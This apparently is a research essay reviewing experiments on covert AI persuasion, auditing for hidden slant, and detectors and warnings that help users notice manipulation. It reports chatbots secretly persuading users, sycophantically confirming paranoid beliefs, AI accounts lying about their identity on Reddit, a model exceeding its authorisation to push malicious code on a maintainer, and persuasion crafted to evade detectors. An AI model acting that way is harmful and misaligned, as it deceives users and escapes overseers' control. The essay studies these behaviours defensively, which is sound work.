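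Velez and colleagues conclude that participants noticed even this restrained persuasion. That is true of the group but misleading about a typical participant. An average rise of 0.13 points could mean that 13 people in 100 moved one step up the scale, or that three in 100 went from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Either way, the great majority answered as they would have done anyway. The 40 per cent who never came across the topic had nothing to notice, but even if the whole rise came from the other 60 per cent, it would average only about 0.2 points for them.

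People were also asked only whether the assistant was pushing something, not what it was, so the ratings can't show how many had connected their suspicion with basic income.

Stealth persuasion wasn't especially well hidden for the amount of influence it had. For both stealth and open persuasion, ratings of "trying to persuade me" rose roughly four times as much as views moved. In the bookshop experiment, hidden persuasion was also about as noticeable as open persuasion, relative to its effect. The effect of stealth persuasion on views is so uncertain that its true ratio could be quite different, but neither experiment supports the idea that a chatbot can change minds on a large scale without users noticing.

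Even a faint impression could put some users off. People in the stealth group were slightly less willing to keep using the assistant or recommend it to a friend. Both differences were 0.11 standard deviations and barely statistically significant. But the group trusted the assistant as much as the control group did and sent it about as many messages. The risk of losing a few users might worry a company with many competitors, but it would be much less of a deterrent to one whose customers have no alternative.

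### What an auditor can see

Someone in the stealth group who read a passing remark about basic income could not know that it came from a secret instruction, because ordinary chatbots sometimes mention basic income too. The pattern appears only when somebody compares many conversations. Over the eight weeks, the assistant argued against the person's view about 10 times per 1,000 people in the control group and about 1,200 times per 1,000 in the stealth group.

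Velez and colleagues argue that outsiders could catch covert persuasion that individual users miss, because any attempt to persuade has to appear in the chatbot's replies. Auditors could regularly send a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers had become more political. A company that tried to push its users to the left or right in general would have to slant answers on many subjects, giving auditors more chances to find it.

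Such an audit could miss some hidden influence. The experimental assistant argued against basic income with its supporters and for it with its opponents, so an auditor who measured only the average slant would have seen the two partly cancel out. An assistant that adapts to what it remembers about a person could also treat a test account with no history differently from Ines. Comparing a model's answers over time would not reveal a slant that had been there since its release, so auditors would have to compare its answers with those of other companies' models or with the facts.

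An audit can also detect a slant without showing whom it has affected. Hardly any participant could have reported the shift, so the researchers needed a control group to find it.

### The persuasion that didn't show up

Sceptics think these results are unsurprising. Simon calls persuasiveness the easy part, and says that getting someone's attention is harder and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. By that estimate, a campaign saves only a quarter to a half of its cost per persuaded voter, even though a language model writes arguments for almost nothing.

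In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looks for effects of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and finds none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of that. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

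This is weak evidence about chatbots. An advertisement made with AI can't answer a voter's objections as a chatbot can. Many other things also move elections, so a one-point effect could easily go undetected.

Tadepalli makes a better argument, based on a campaign that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7 per cent of the targeted voters replied, and between 10 and 20 per cent of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is two or three of every thousand people targeted. Tadepalli also notes that OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations using its models described five operations, none of which attracted much of a real audience. That record leaves out undiscovered operations, but it contains no evidence that the technology is irresistible.

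Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. He places AI's overall persuasive ability between that of an ordinary person and an ordinary professional. But Linch describes one success outside the laboratory, in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts lied freely. One claimed to be a rape victim and another a trauma counsellor. They changed more minds than about 98 per cent of the forum's human users.

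The people on that forum had asked for arguments, so the AI accounts already had the attention that the campaign's chatbots couldn't get. This suggests a limit to the sceptics' case. They have good evidence that it is hard to start a conversation about something people don't want to discuss, but that obstacle disappears when people bring up the subject themselves.

### When people raise the subject themselves

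Velez and colleagues tested something close to this before their main experiment. They paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For about a week, it had secret instructions to tell a random half of the 4,423 participants that social media was good for mental health and to give the others a balanced account. The one-sided version moved views by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one. The effect was 0.10 standard deviations three weeks later and undetectable after nine weeks.

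The effect was about five times as large as the one for basic income, even though the instructions were just as secret and forbade the assistant to reveal that it was taking a side. Secrecy doesn't seem to explain why the persuasion about basic income was weaker. The assistant had too little opportunity to persuade people until they were discussing the relevant subject.

Everyday conversations rarely give a chatbot such an opening on politics. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, Claude's maker, showing that only about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. But the shopper who asks for headphones has raised the subject that the shop wants to influence, and so has Ines when she asks about her savings. The experiment on basic income is therefore a poor guide to how a hidden instruction could affect either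 of them. People also ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and quarrels, and have a practical reason to act on the answers.

Sharma and colleagues looked for harm in conversations of this kind by having Claude rate 1.5 million conversations that people had with it during one week in December 2025. Claude rated each conversation's potential, from none to severe, for each of the three parts of disempowerment as they define it: false beliefs, inauthentic judgements, and actions that don't fit the person's values. They measured potential because a transcript seldom shows what a person ended up believing.

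Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of harm was much more common on personal subjects. It appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those on health, but in less than 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up some 40 per cent of all use.

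In conversations that could distort users' beliefs, Claude agreed too readily with what they already thought much more often than it invented facts, which it seldom did. This agreement was most commonly about what someone else was thinking or feeling. In some of the worst cases, users described ordinary coincidences as signs that people were spying on them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". Users usually asked for this reassurance and then built on it, and nobody had instructed Claude to influence them.

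In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's words in a way that didn't fit their values, for example by sending a partner a message it had written. But the researchers often identified those cases because the user expressed regret, so their low ratings are unsurprising. The figures suggest that users can approve of a conversation that harmed them if they haven't noticed the harm.

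In one group of about 50 cases, users who had come to believe in conspiracies or other distorted stories acted on those beliefs by cancelling subscriptions, ending relationships or sending confrontational messages, and most still believed the story afterwards. By contrast, people who had sent messages written by Claude often regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". People who send a bad message soon get a bad reply, but someone who believes that their relatives are spying on them may read the relatives' denials as further evidence.

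### Harm that nobody reports

Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations. They treat this as a minimum because they could count a case only if the user wrote something that revealed it. They would miss people who acted on bad advice but never mentioned it, and people who still believe what they heard have no reason to complain. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't connect advice given in one conversation with a decision reported in a later one.

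The method also finds dramatic errors more easily than subtle ones, so it would be especially likely to miss well-made manipulation. A model that reads transcripts can recognise that a story about surveillance by secret agents is implausible. It would have much more trouble with Ines's conversations, which look like ordinary financial advice unless the reader knows who owns the fund.

The study could also overstate AI's influence. If one conversation in 2,000 is a real case, a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 2,000 would produce about as many false cases as real ones. Over 95 per cent of the classifier's ratings came within one level of a human's, which isn't precise enough to rule this out. The study also had no control group, so it couldn't show how many of these users would have come to believe the same things anyway.

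Even very low rates can involve many people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. This reasoning is weaker for elections. Velez and colleagues note that a shift of one percentage point could decide a close vote, but the chatbot would have to push most of its users the same way, and by their own estimate the true shift might be zero. Personal harm can occur even when a chatbot pushes users in different directions. If it wrongly persuades one man that his wife despises him and another that his wife adores him, the errors cancel out in an average, but both men still have false beliefs about their marriages.

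Some influence needs to work on only one person to affect many. AISI describes an incident in the summer of 2026 in which a model, while trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge, went beyond what its testers had authorised and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source software project to accept malicious code. A maintainer decides what goes into software that many other people may run. Eight weeks of hidden influence moved the average voter little, but that finding doesn't help much in judging the danger of an attempt like this.

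## Does exposure to AI persuasion make people worse at noticing it?

Some people in Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations kept believing distorted stories even after acting on them. Talking to the chatbot may have weakened their ability to see through such stories. But nobody measured that ability beforehand, so we can't tell from the transcripts whether it got worse.

### What would show a decline

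A convincing test would measure how well people notice manipulation before and after exposure to AI persuasion. It would need a control group that took both tests without the exposure, because scores also change when people get bored or learn from the first test. The second test would have to use new material, since someone who had learned that one shop's assistant promotes a particular product could otherwise pass by remembering that. A follow-up some weeks later would show whether any decline outlasted the day's tiredness.

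No known study does all of this, though one may exist. The closest is *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* by Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025). In three sessions over four weeks, 67 participants judged whether news photographs and headlines were real or fake. In each session they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items alone.

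People were about 21 percentage points more accurate with the chatbot's help than before they received it. But their accuracy on the new items they judged afterwards fell over the month, ending 15.3 points lower than in the first session. Nearly all of the drop came from mistaking fakes for real items. Rani and colleagues suggest that people had learned to trust the chatbot to do the checking and may have become less vigilant themselves.

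If people had lost a skill, though, they should still have lacked it when they came back two weeks later. Their scores before using the chatbot in each session fell by only 6.8 points over the month. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, which is wide enough to allow for a serious lasting loss or for none. Rani and colleagues think people partly recovered between sessions, and that fatigue or short-term dependence on the chatbot explains at least some of the larger drop.

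The experiment also had no control group, as the researchers acknowledge, so people might have tried less hard in their third 40-minute session even without a chatbot. Because the chatbot was honest, even a clear result would have been about persuasion in general rather than manipulation. The experiment also measured how well people spotted fake news, not whether they noticed a conversation partner trying to influence them.

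Participants' own accounts don't help much to answer this question. The researchers classed 18 of the 67 as doubting the chatbot at first but later feeling that it had taught them something, although the group's unaided scores had not improved. These categories need some caution, because the paper uses the same quote from one participant as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

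### Trusting the AI that misled you

Manipulation might weaken people's defences by making them trust the manipulator more. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested something close to this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated how likely it was to be true, and discussed it with a language model for a few minutes. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory, and in three experiments they allowed it to invent evidence.

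In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. About a quarter of the checkable claims it made to support the theories were false.

| | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief (0–100) | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Rise in trust in AI (1–7) | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| "Told me things I hadn't heard" (1–10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Strength of its arguments (1–5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |

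People the AI misled trusted AI more afterward than people it had argued out of a conspiracy theory, and they rated it as no more biased. Costello and colleagues suggest that a model promoting a conspiracy theory seems more informative because its claims are surprising, and friendlier because it supports a suspicion the person already partly holds.

However, the difference in trust is only 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and it was not statistically significant in the second experiment. Trust rose in both groups, and there was no control group without a conversation, so much of the rise may come from talking with an articulate AI about a subject the participants chose themselves. The paper also reports a conflicting result from an analysis that pools all four experiments, in which the AI that argued *against* the theories received higher trust and better ratings. Either the later experiments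 had different results or the sentence reporting this analysis swaps the two groups by mistake.

The paper's results allow a rough estimate of how much the extra trust could matter. In the first experiment, the AI's two sets of instructions left people about 26 points apart. Across the four experiments, this kind of gap was 5.4 points wider for each standard deviation of initial trust in AI. Being misled rather than corrected raised trust by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Even if trust itself makes people easier to sway, which this correlation doesn't prove, that extra trust would widen the gap by only about half a point. The whole rise in trust after a misleading conversation would widen it by less than two points. Many such conversations might have a larger effect, but nobody has tested that.

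An exploratory analysis gives a little more support to the worry that accepting one false belief makes people more likely to accept others. People the AI had persuaded to believe one conspiracy theory also became more inclined to believe others it hadn't mentioned. But those it had persuaded to reject a theory became less inclined to believe others, so the effect may reflect how people normally generalise from an argument rather than damage to their judgement.

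People in the misled group could evidently still change their minds when shown the error, which counts against lasting damage. After these participants had given their ratings, the researchers told them that the AI had probably lied, and a second chatbot rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started.

Participants didn't have to find the error themselves, though, and the correction came within minutes. The researchers asked again about belief but not about trust, so we don't know whether people also became warier of AI, which is what would protect them next time. One participant went from 49 to 99 per cent sure that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour, then down to 10 per cent after talking to the second chatbot. That is a good outcome, but someone who believes whichever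 chatbot they spoke to last would give the same three answers.

### Out of practice

People might also become worse at noticing manipulation because they stop doing the kind of thinking it requires. The most direct causal evidence comes from the three experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Participants worked through a series of problems, and some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, which could give them the answer on request. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems. Each session took about 15 minutes.

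| Task | People analysed | Solved: had AI / never had AI | Skipped: had AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with the AI could copy its answers, so weaker participants tended to stay in the AI group and be excluded from the other. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took first without AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the gap in skipping could be due to chance.

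How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65 per cent of the final problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who asked for hints. Participants chose how to use it, so the groups may have differed in other ways, although they did about equally well on the first test. Participants also lost nothing by skipping a problem. The researchers tested them straight away, so it is unknown whether the effect lasts until the next day or grows with daily use.

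*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) studied "cognitive surrender", which is adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. Participants solved puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which gave the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and confidently gave the tempting wrong answer to others.

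In the first experiment, people without a chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. People with a chatbot got 71 per cent right when it was accurate and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its advice about 80 per cent of the time. They were also more confident overall than people without a chatbot (77 against 65 on a 100-point scale), and their confidence did not fall reliably when they got more wrong advice.

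The figure of 80 per cent overstates the harm, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. The drop of about 14 points in accuracy is a better measure. That drop is large, but it only shows how people behave while the AI is available, so it doesn't tell us whether the effect lasts.

One result from the second experiment even suggests that using the chatbot had little effect on how well people reasoned afterwards. Participants could use it on every puzzle except one, which was placed at random among the seven. If having a chatbot quickly dulled people's reasoning, they should have done badly on that puzzle. Without time pressure, they got it right 46.9 per cent of the time, almost the same as the people in the first experiment who never had a chatbot. This comparison is rough, because the two experiments recruited different people and some participants reached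 that puzzle before they had used the chatbot.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people given AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. Ines could have protected her savings by saying "I don't know" until she had checked. But this experiment also tested people while they had the advice in front of them, and it used questions the AI nearly always got wrong, which is not how people normally experience AI.

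Outside short experiments, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) links generative AI to less time spent on maths problems and weaker retention. Rani and colleagues mention a study of doctors that is more relevant here because it concerns a detection skill. After working with an AI that helped them find signs of cancer, the doctors became worse at finding them alone. That study was observational, and the AI had been doing the detecting for them. Few people have an AI that detects manipulation for them, so few could become dependent on one.

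### Why a survey can't settle it

The most often cited work on AI and critical thinking is a survey, *AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025). Gerlich questioned 666 people in the United Kingdom, recruited through social media, and found that heavier users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. The paper gives the correlation as −0.49 in one place and −0.68 in another, either of which would be strong for a survey of this kind.

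But people who dislike effortful thinking may use AI more to avoid it. The youngest participants used AI most and scored lowest, and they might have scored lower than older participants even if AI had never existed. Gerlich adjusted for age, education and similar traits, which accounts only for the traits he measured.

He also found that cognitive offloading statistically accounts for much of the relationship. This is consistent with AI use leading to offloading and offloading leading to weaker thinking, but also with weaker thinkers offloading more and therefore using more AI. The study surveyed people only once, so it can't establish which came first. The critical thinking score also relied partly on people's descriptions of themselves, and almost half of the sample had doctorates, which makes it an unusual group to generalise from.

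In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, frequent AI users were harder to sway than other people. This correlation has the same limits as Gerlich's, so it doesn't show that using AI makes people resistant. But anyone who treats Gerlich's correlation as evidence of damage should explain why this one isn't evidence of protection.

### Would worse problem-solvers be easier to manipulate?

If AI does make people worse at fractions and puzzles, it might also make them worse at noticing manipulation, because both take mental effort, and people seem to put in less of it after using AI. Noticing that an assistant has undersold the rival headphones, for example, takes this kind of effort. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong advice.

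But people also notice manipulation by asking what the other side wants, and someone who is bad at fractions can be very good at that. Conversely, the naive user in the simulations of sycophantic chatbots calculates perfectly but never questions how the chatbot chooses its facts. The AI in the fraction experiments also gave honest, correct answers, so the people who later gave up sooner had learned to expect quick help, which is different from learning to overlook manipulation.

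AI use might also make people less inclined to use their ability without weakening the ability itself. The experiments on persistence fit this explanation at least as well as they fit a loss of ability, because people don't forget how to subtract fractions within fifteen minutes.

### Five days of advice, and longer

A single conversation probably has little lasting effect. In one of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, an AI or a professional canvasser asked people to donate to charity, and neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. If exposure does weaken people's judgement, it more likely does so through repetition.

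*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot had access to earlier conversations, another had the person's answers to a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the person. With all three, people felt closer to the chatbot each day, rated it as more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. The daily increases were small, between about 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, and personalisation mostly didn't affect them.

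At the end of the study, participants had to think of unusual uses for a household object. The chatbot offered suggestions, some of them impossible, and participants believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers. Those with a personalised chatbot accepted no more impossible suggestions than the others. This task was the closest the study came to testing vigilance, but it can't show whether five days of chatbot use had changed people's vigilance, because Akbulut and colleagues gave it only once and everyone who took it had used a chatbot all week.

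Another result matters more for someone like Ines, whose best protection was her sister. After five days, people who had used the chatbot with memory or the one with no personal information were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than before. People whose chatbot knew their questionnaire answers showed no such fall with friends and experts. Someone who asks others less often has fewer chances to hear that a chatbot is wrong, even if their own judgement is as good as ever. The study had no group without a chatbot, however, so the researchers can't be sure that the conversations caused the fall.

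People can also come to trust a chatbot more without becoming less vigilant. These chatbots weren't meant to manipulate anyone, and people who get useful advice for five days have good reason to trust the source more. Akbulut and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people rarely adopted an AI's moral advice when it was badly justified, so users still examine the reasons they get.

People who interact with AI for longer and in more personal ways tend to find its content more persuasive, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Longer use could cause this, but people who already find AI persuasive presumably also talk to it more. Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment is the best existing model for testing whether exposure makes people worse at noticing persuasion, because it had a covertly persuasive assistant and a control group. However, they didn't test whether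 participants had become worse at noticing persuasion elsewhere.

### Once bitten

Exposure might also make people better at noticing manipulation. Someone who discovers that a shop's AI assistant had instructions to push the Corvo may be suspicious of the next shop's assistant too.

There is some evidence that people react when they find out about the persuasion. In the study by Salvi and colleagues, some bookshop customers gave up their books after the explanation. The researchers had not expected this and attributed it to reactance, the resistance people feel when they think someone is trying to control them. But these customers were reconsidering a choice they had already made, and nobody tested whether they were more alert to persuasion the next time they shopped.

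Knowing how the persuasion works before encountering it also seems to help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found in two experiments that people's political views changed about half as much when they were briefly warned that language models can be instructed to persuade and may select the information they present. If a brief warning can do that, finding out that a chatbot has fooled you might do at least as much.

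But people can learn from manipulation only if they discover it, and a manipulator who succeeds has no reason to tell them. Exposure could therefore make people who find out more suspicious and people who never do more trusting. Even immediate feedback may not be enough. In a third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and gave them feedback on each puzzle. This may have weakened cognitive surrender, but people still did worse when the chatbot was wrong.

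### Comparing the evidence

The causal evidence is strongest for lost practice, because researchers assigned AI at random and then took it away. But those experiments measured effort on fractions and reading, minutes later. The conspiracy experiments are more relevant because they involve real deception, but the rise in trust was tiny and the paper reports it inconsistently. The evidence on repeated use covers the most realistic conditions, but it is the weakest causally because everyone in Akbulut and colleagues' study used a chatbot.

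The idea that exposure teaches people to be suspicious is no better supported, because its evidence comes from people whom researchers told about the manipulation. None of this work measures whether people whom an AI has manipulated are worse at noticing it the next time. Anyone who believes that exposure weakens this ability, or that it doesn't, is currently guessing how one kind of result carries over to another.

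### An experiment that would decide it

Researchers could find out with methods they already use. They might randomly assign 1,600 people to four equal groups for eight weeks:

- **Manipulated:** people use an assistant that secretly promotes particular options when they ask about shopping, money or health.
- **Manipulated and told:** people use the same assistant, but each week the researchers reveal what it promoted and how.
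- **Honest assistant:** people use an assistant with no hidden aims.
- **No assistant:** people use an ordinary search engine.

Everyone would take a detection test before the eight weeks, just after them and three months later. In each test, they would read 20 new conversations between a customer and an unfamiliar assistant, which would be honest in half of them. They would say whether the assistant was steering the customer and, if so, towards what. The researchers would pay for correct answers and count false alarms as well as misses. They would draw all three tests at random from one pool of conversations, so that the later tests were no harder than the first.

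People taking the test know to look for steering, so it could miss a loss of everyday alertness. Before each test, participants should also use a new shopping assistant that promotes a product, then say what they noticed. A random half would be reminded to watch for manipulation before using the assistant. If exposure had only made people stop looking, the reminder should close most of the gap between the exposure groups.

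| Result, compared with the other groups | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the manipulated group gets worse | Manipulation weakens detection |
| Everyone with an assistant gets worse | Relying on AI weakens detection, whether or not it manipulates |
| The manipulated group notices less while shopping, but not after a reminder | People have stopped looking but still have the ability |
| The loss disappears within three months | The damage is temporary |
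| The group that learned the truth improves | Discovering manipulation teaches people to spot it |

Four hundred people per group should be enough to give the researchers roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two groups. This assumes that people judge 60 per cent of the conversations correctly on average, that their true ability varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that each person judges 20 conversations. Chance alone would then produce a standard deviation of about 11 points, bringing the standard deviation of the scores to about 15. Finding no difference would make a large effect unlikely.

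Dropouts could bias the result. People who notice that their assistant is manipulating them may stop using it and leave the study. The less observant would remain, so the manipulated group would seem to have got worse at noticing manipulation even if nobody in it had changed. To avoid this, the researchers would have to give the later tests to everyone they assigned to a group, including those who quit.

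The experiment also raises an ethical problem. If the hypothesis is right, it will damage some participants' judgement, and an explanation at the end may not repair that damage. The researchers could limit other harms by having the assistant promote only options as good as the alternatives, as the bookshop's chatbots did. They could also test a small group after two weeks and stop the experiment if its scores had already fallen.

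## Can warnings and training help without making people distrust everything?

Ines needs help whether the assistant has weakened her judgement or only taken advantage of it. A warning could reach her during the conversation, or training could prepare her beforehand. Convincing her that chatbots always lie would be the simplest protection, but it would also make her ignore one that told her about the fund's fees. Useful protection has to make people reject bad advice while still accepting good advice, and most experiments measure only whether they reject bad advice.

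### Labelling the tactics as they happen

Smith and colleagues found the largest effect with DISARM, an interface that labels a chatbot's manipulative messages during the conversation. Each of their 488 American participants picked a question they might ask a chatbot, such as how to manage their money, and sent the chatbot seven to ten messages. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging people towards risky financial decisions. It could use 17 tactics, including flattery and appeals to authority, and it backed off when people resisted.

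Everyone talked to the same chatbot, but 238 of them used DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice in the middle of their screen warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative. A small tag under each manipulative reply, including the earlier ones, described the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on a tagged reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic and its hidden aim, and explained how the tactic might be affecting them. A summary styled like a nutrition label counted the manipulative replies so far and described what a healthier assistant would have done.

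Without DISARM, people moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points when it was used, a reduction of 78 per cent. The margin of error puts the difference between about 8 and 16 points, so the effect is substantial even at the low end.

People's confidence in their answers rose by about 11 points in both groups. Someone who has examined and rejected a bad argument has some reason to feel surer, but confidence rose just as much among people the chatbot had misled. Feeling surer after a conversation therefore doesn't mean that it has informed you.

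The labels reduced people's trust in the chatbot's good intentions more than their willingness to act on its advice. On a seven-point scale, that trust was 3.5 with DISARM and 5.0 without. DISARM users challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6 per cent of their messages, for example by asking "are you trying to manipulate me". They argued with the content of its advice about six times as often, and in about 40 per cent of messages they didn't push back at all. These figures include the three messages each person sent before the first warning. Even if every challenge to the chatbot's motives came after that warning, such challenges would appear in only about 7 per cent of the later messages.

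The experiment had no honest chatbot. A person who reacted to the first notice by refusing to believe anything further would have done as well as one who weighed each reply, so the result can't distinguish good judgement from distrust. Trust in AI assistants in general fell in both groups, but the researchers measured it after telling everyone about the manipulation, and that explanation may have caused much of the fall. However, DISARM users lost more of their belief that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind than the other group did.

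### The labels came from the chatbot's own plan

In DISARM, the chatbot wrote down any tactic it would use and any hidden aim it would pursue before each reply. The interface turned this plan into labels, so nothing had to be detected. Smith and colleagues did this to test the labels separately from a detector's accuracy. But a company that secretly promotes its own fund won't publish its assistant's plans.

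The team also tried a language model that read only the conversation, and compared its labels with those that two of the researchers had given 100 replies. They measured agreement with *kappa*, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. If each labeller marks half the replies as manipulative, they will agree on 50 per cent by chance, and a kappa of 0.1 means agreeing on 55 per cent. The language model's kappas were between 0.01 and 0.11. The two researchers' kappas with each other were only 0.35 to 0.49, and it is hard to train or grade a detector when careful people disagree about the right answers.

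Persuasion is even harder to detect when it is subtle. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) introduces Persuaficial, a collection of about 65,000 persuasive texts in six languages. Language models generated them from human-written texts such as news articles, diplomats' posts and Reddit arguments. The team asked four language models to tell persuasive texts from neutral ones and scored them with F1, which combines the share of persuasive texts they caught with the share of texts they flagged that were in fact persuasive.

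On the English texts, detectors scored almost 10 per cent higher on persuasion that AI wrote freely than on human persuasion, but about 20 per cent lower when the AI was told to make its persuasion "more subtle and harder to detect". These were short passages, not conversations, and newer models may make better detectors. Even a weak detector could be useful. In the bookshop, chatbots lost much of their influence when they had to hide it, so a detector that catches only blatant persuasion might push manipulators towards less effective methods.

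### A dog that barks at chatbots

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that has no access to the chatbot's plans. In their experiment, 150 Americans used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and research a work presentation. The chatbot's script called for manipulation in 10 of its 28 replies. In one of these, it warmly praised one of two hotels and gave the other a single flat sentence, although the first had lower ratings and cost more.

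Some participants had a cartoon dog beside the chat. When a separate language model flagged possible manipulation, the dog barked, named the suspected type and prompted the person to think again. Others got a briefing on manipulative tactics before they started.

| Help (30 people per group) | Followed the manipulative suggestions |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% |
| Briefing, then writing a manipulative message themselves | 59.3% |
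| Barking dog, with a warning people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Barking dog, with a warning they had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warnings clearly beat no help. Of the people who got them, 13 per cent chose the worse hotel, compared with 50 per cent of people with no help. The groups were small, so the differences between the four kinds of help could be due to chance.

Participants could also flag any message they found manipulative, but 80 per cent never flagged any of the scripted ones. People with dismissable warnings flagged about as few as people with no help, perhaps because they saw no point in reporting a message the dog had just barked at. These warnings seem to have changed what people did, but the people who got them didn't rate manipulation as more present when asked afterwards. That is harder to explain, because the dog had barked at about 13 of the 28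 replies.

The results don't establish that people became better at telling manipulative suggestions from helpful ones. Someone who did the opposite of whatever the chatbot recommended would also have picked the better hotel, and the table covers only manipulative suggestions, so it doesn't show whether people also turned down helpful ones.

### A few sentences beforehand

A general warning can be given without a detector. In a study of 3,208 Americans, Orchinik and Rand tested a brief warning that language models can be told to persuade. The warning roughly halved the change in people's political views. Also telling some people which way the model would argue gave them no detectable extra protection.

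The exact estimate, a cut of 48 per cent, combines percentages calculated separately for each topic. The average change without the warning was about 8 points, and the warning reduced it by about 2, which is closer to a quarter. The 8-point average is very uncertain, so the true reduction could be about a quarter or about half.

The warning did not significantly lower people's trust in generative AI. The estimated fall was 0.8 points out of 100, and the margin of error makes a fall of more than about 2.4 unlikely. This is encouraging, but people can say they trust AI as much as before and still dismiss the next honest answer. Every model in these experiments had instructions to persuade, and Orchinik and Rand say the warning's effect on beneficial persuasion still needs testing.

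Other warnings have been less effective. The notice that AI may be biased had almost no effect in the experiment on economic beliefs, perhaps because it didn't mention that anyone might want to persuade the reader. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot. Labels that disclosed the sycophancy lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations but did little to reduce its influence. Some readers treat a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, according to *The Transparency Trap* (2026), which also suggests that people stop noticing a banner they have seen many times.

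DISARM may have worked better because it pointed to a particular phrase and explained its purpose. But Smith and colleagues tested all of DISARM's parts together, so they can't tell which of them helped.

### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Psychologists distinguish better judgement from greater suspicion using *signal detection theory*, which grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator who reports every blip never misses a plane but also sends fighters to chase static. Stafford explains in *Helping people spot misinformation* that such decisions depend on two separate things. *Discrimination* is the ability to tell planes from static, and *bias* is a general readiness to give one answer rather than the other.

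The usual measure of discrimination is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of manipulative conversations flagged) − z(share of honest conversations flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50 per cent into 0, 60 per cent into 0.25 and 80 per cent into 0.84. For 40 and 20 per cent, the values are −0.25 and −0.84. Suppose a training course teaches people to spot manipulative chatbots:

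| | Manipulative conversations flagged | Honest conversations flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 60% | 20% | 1.09 |
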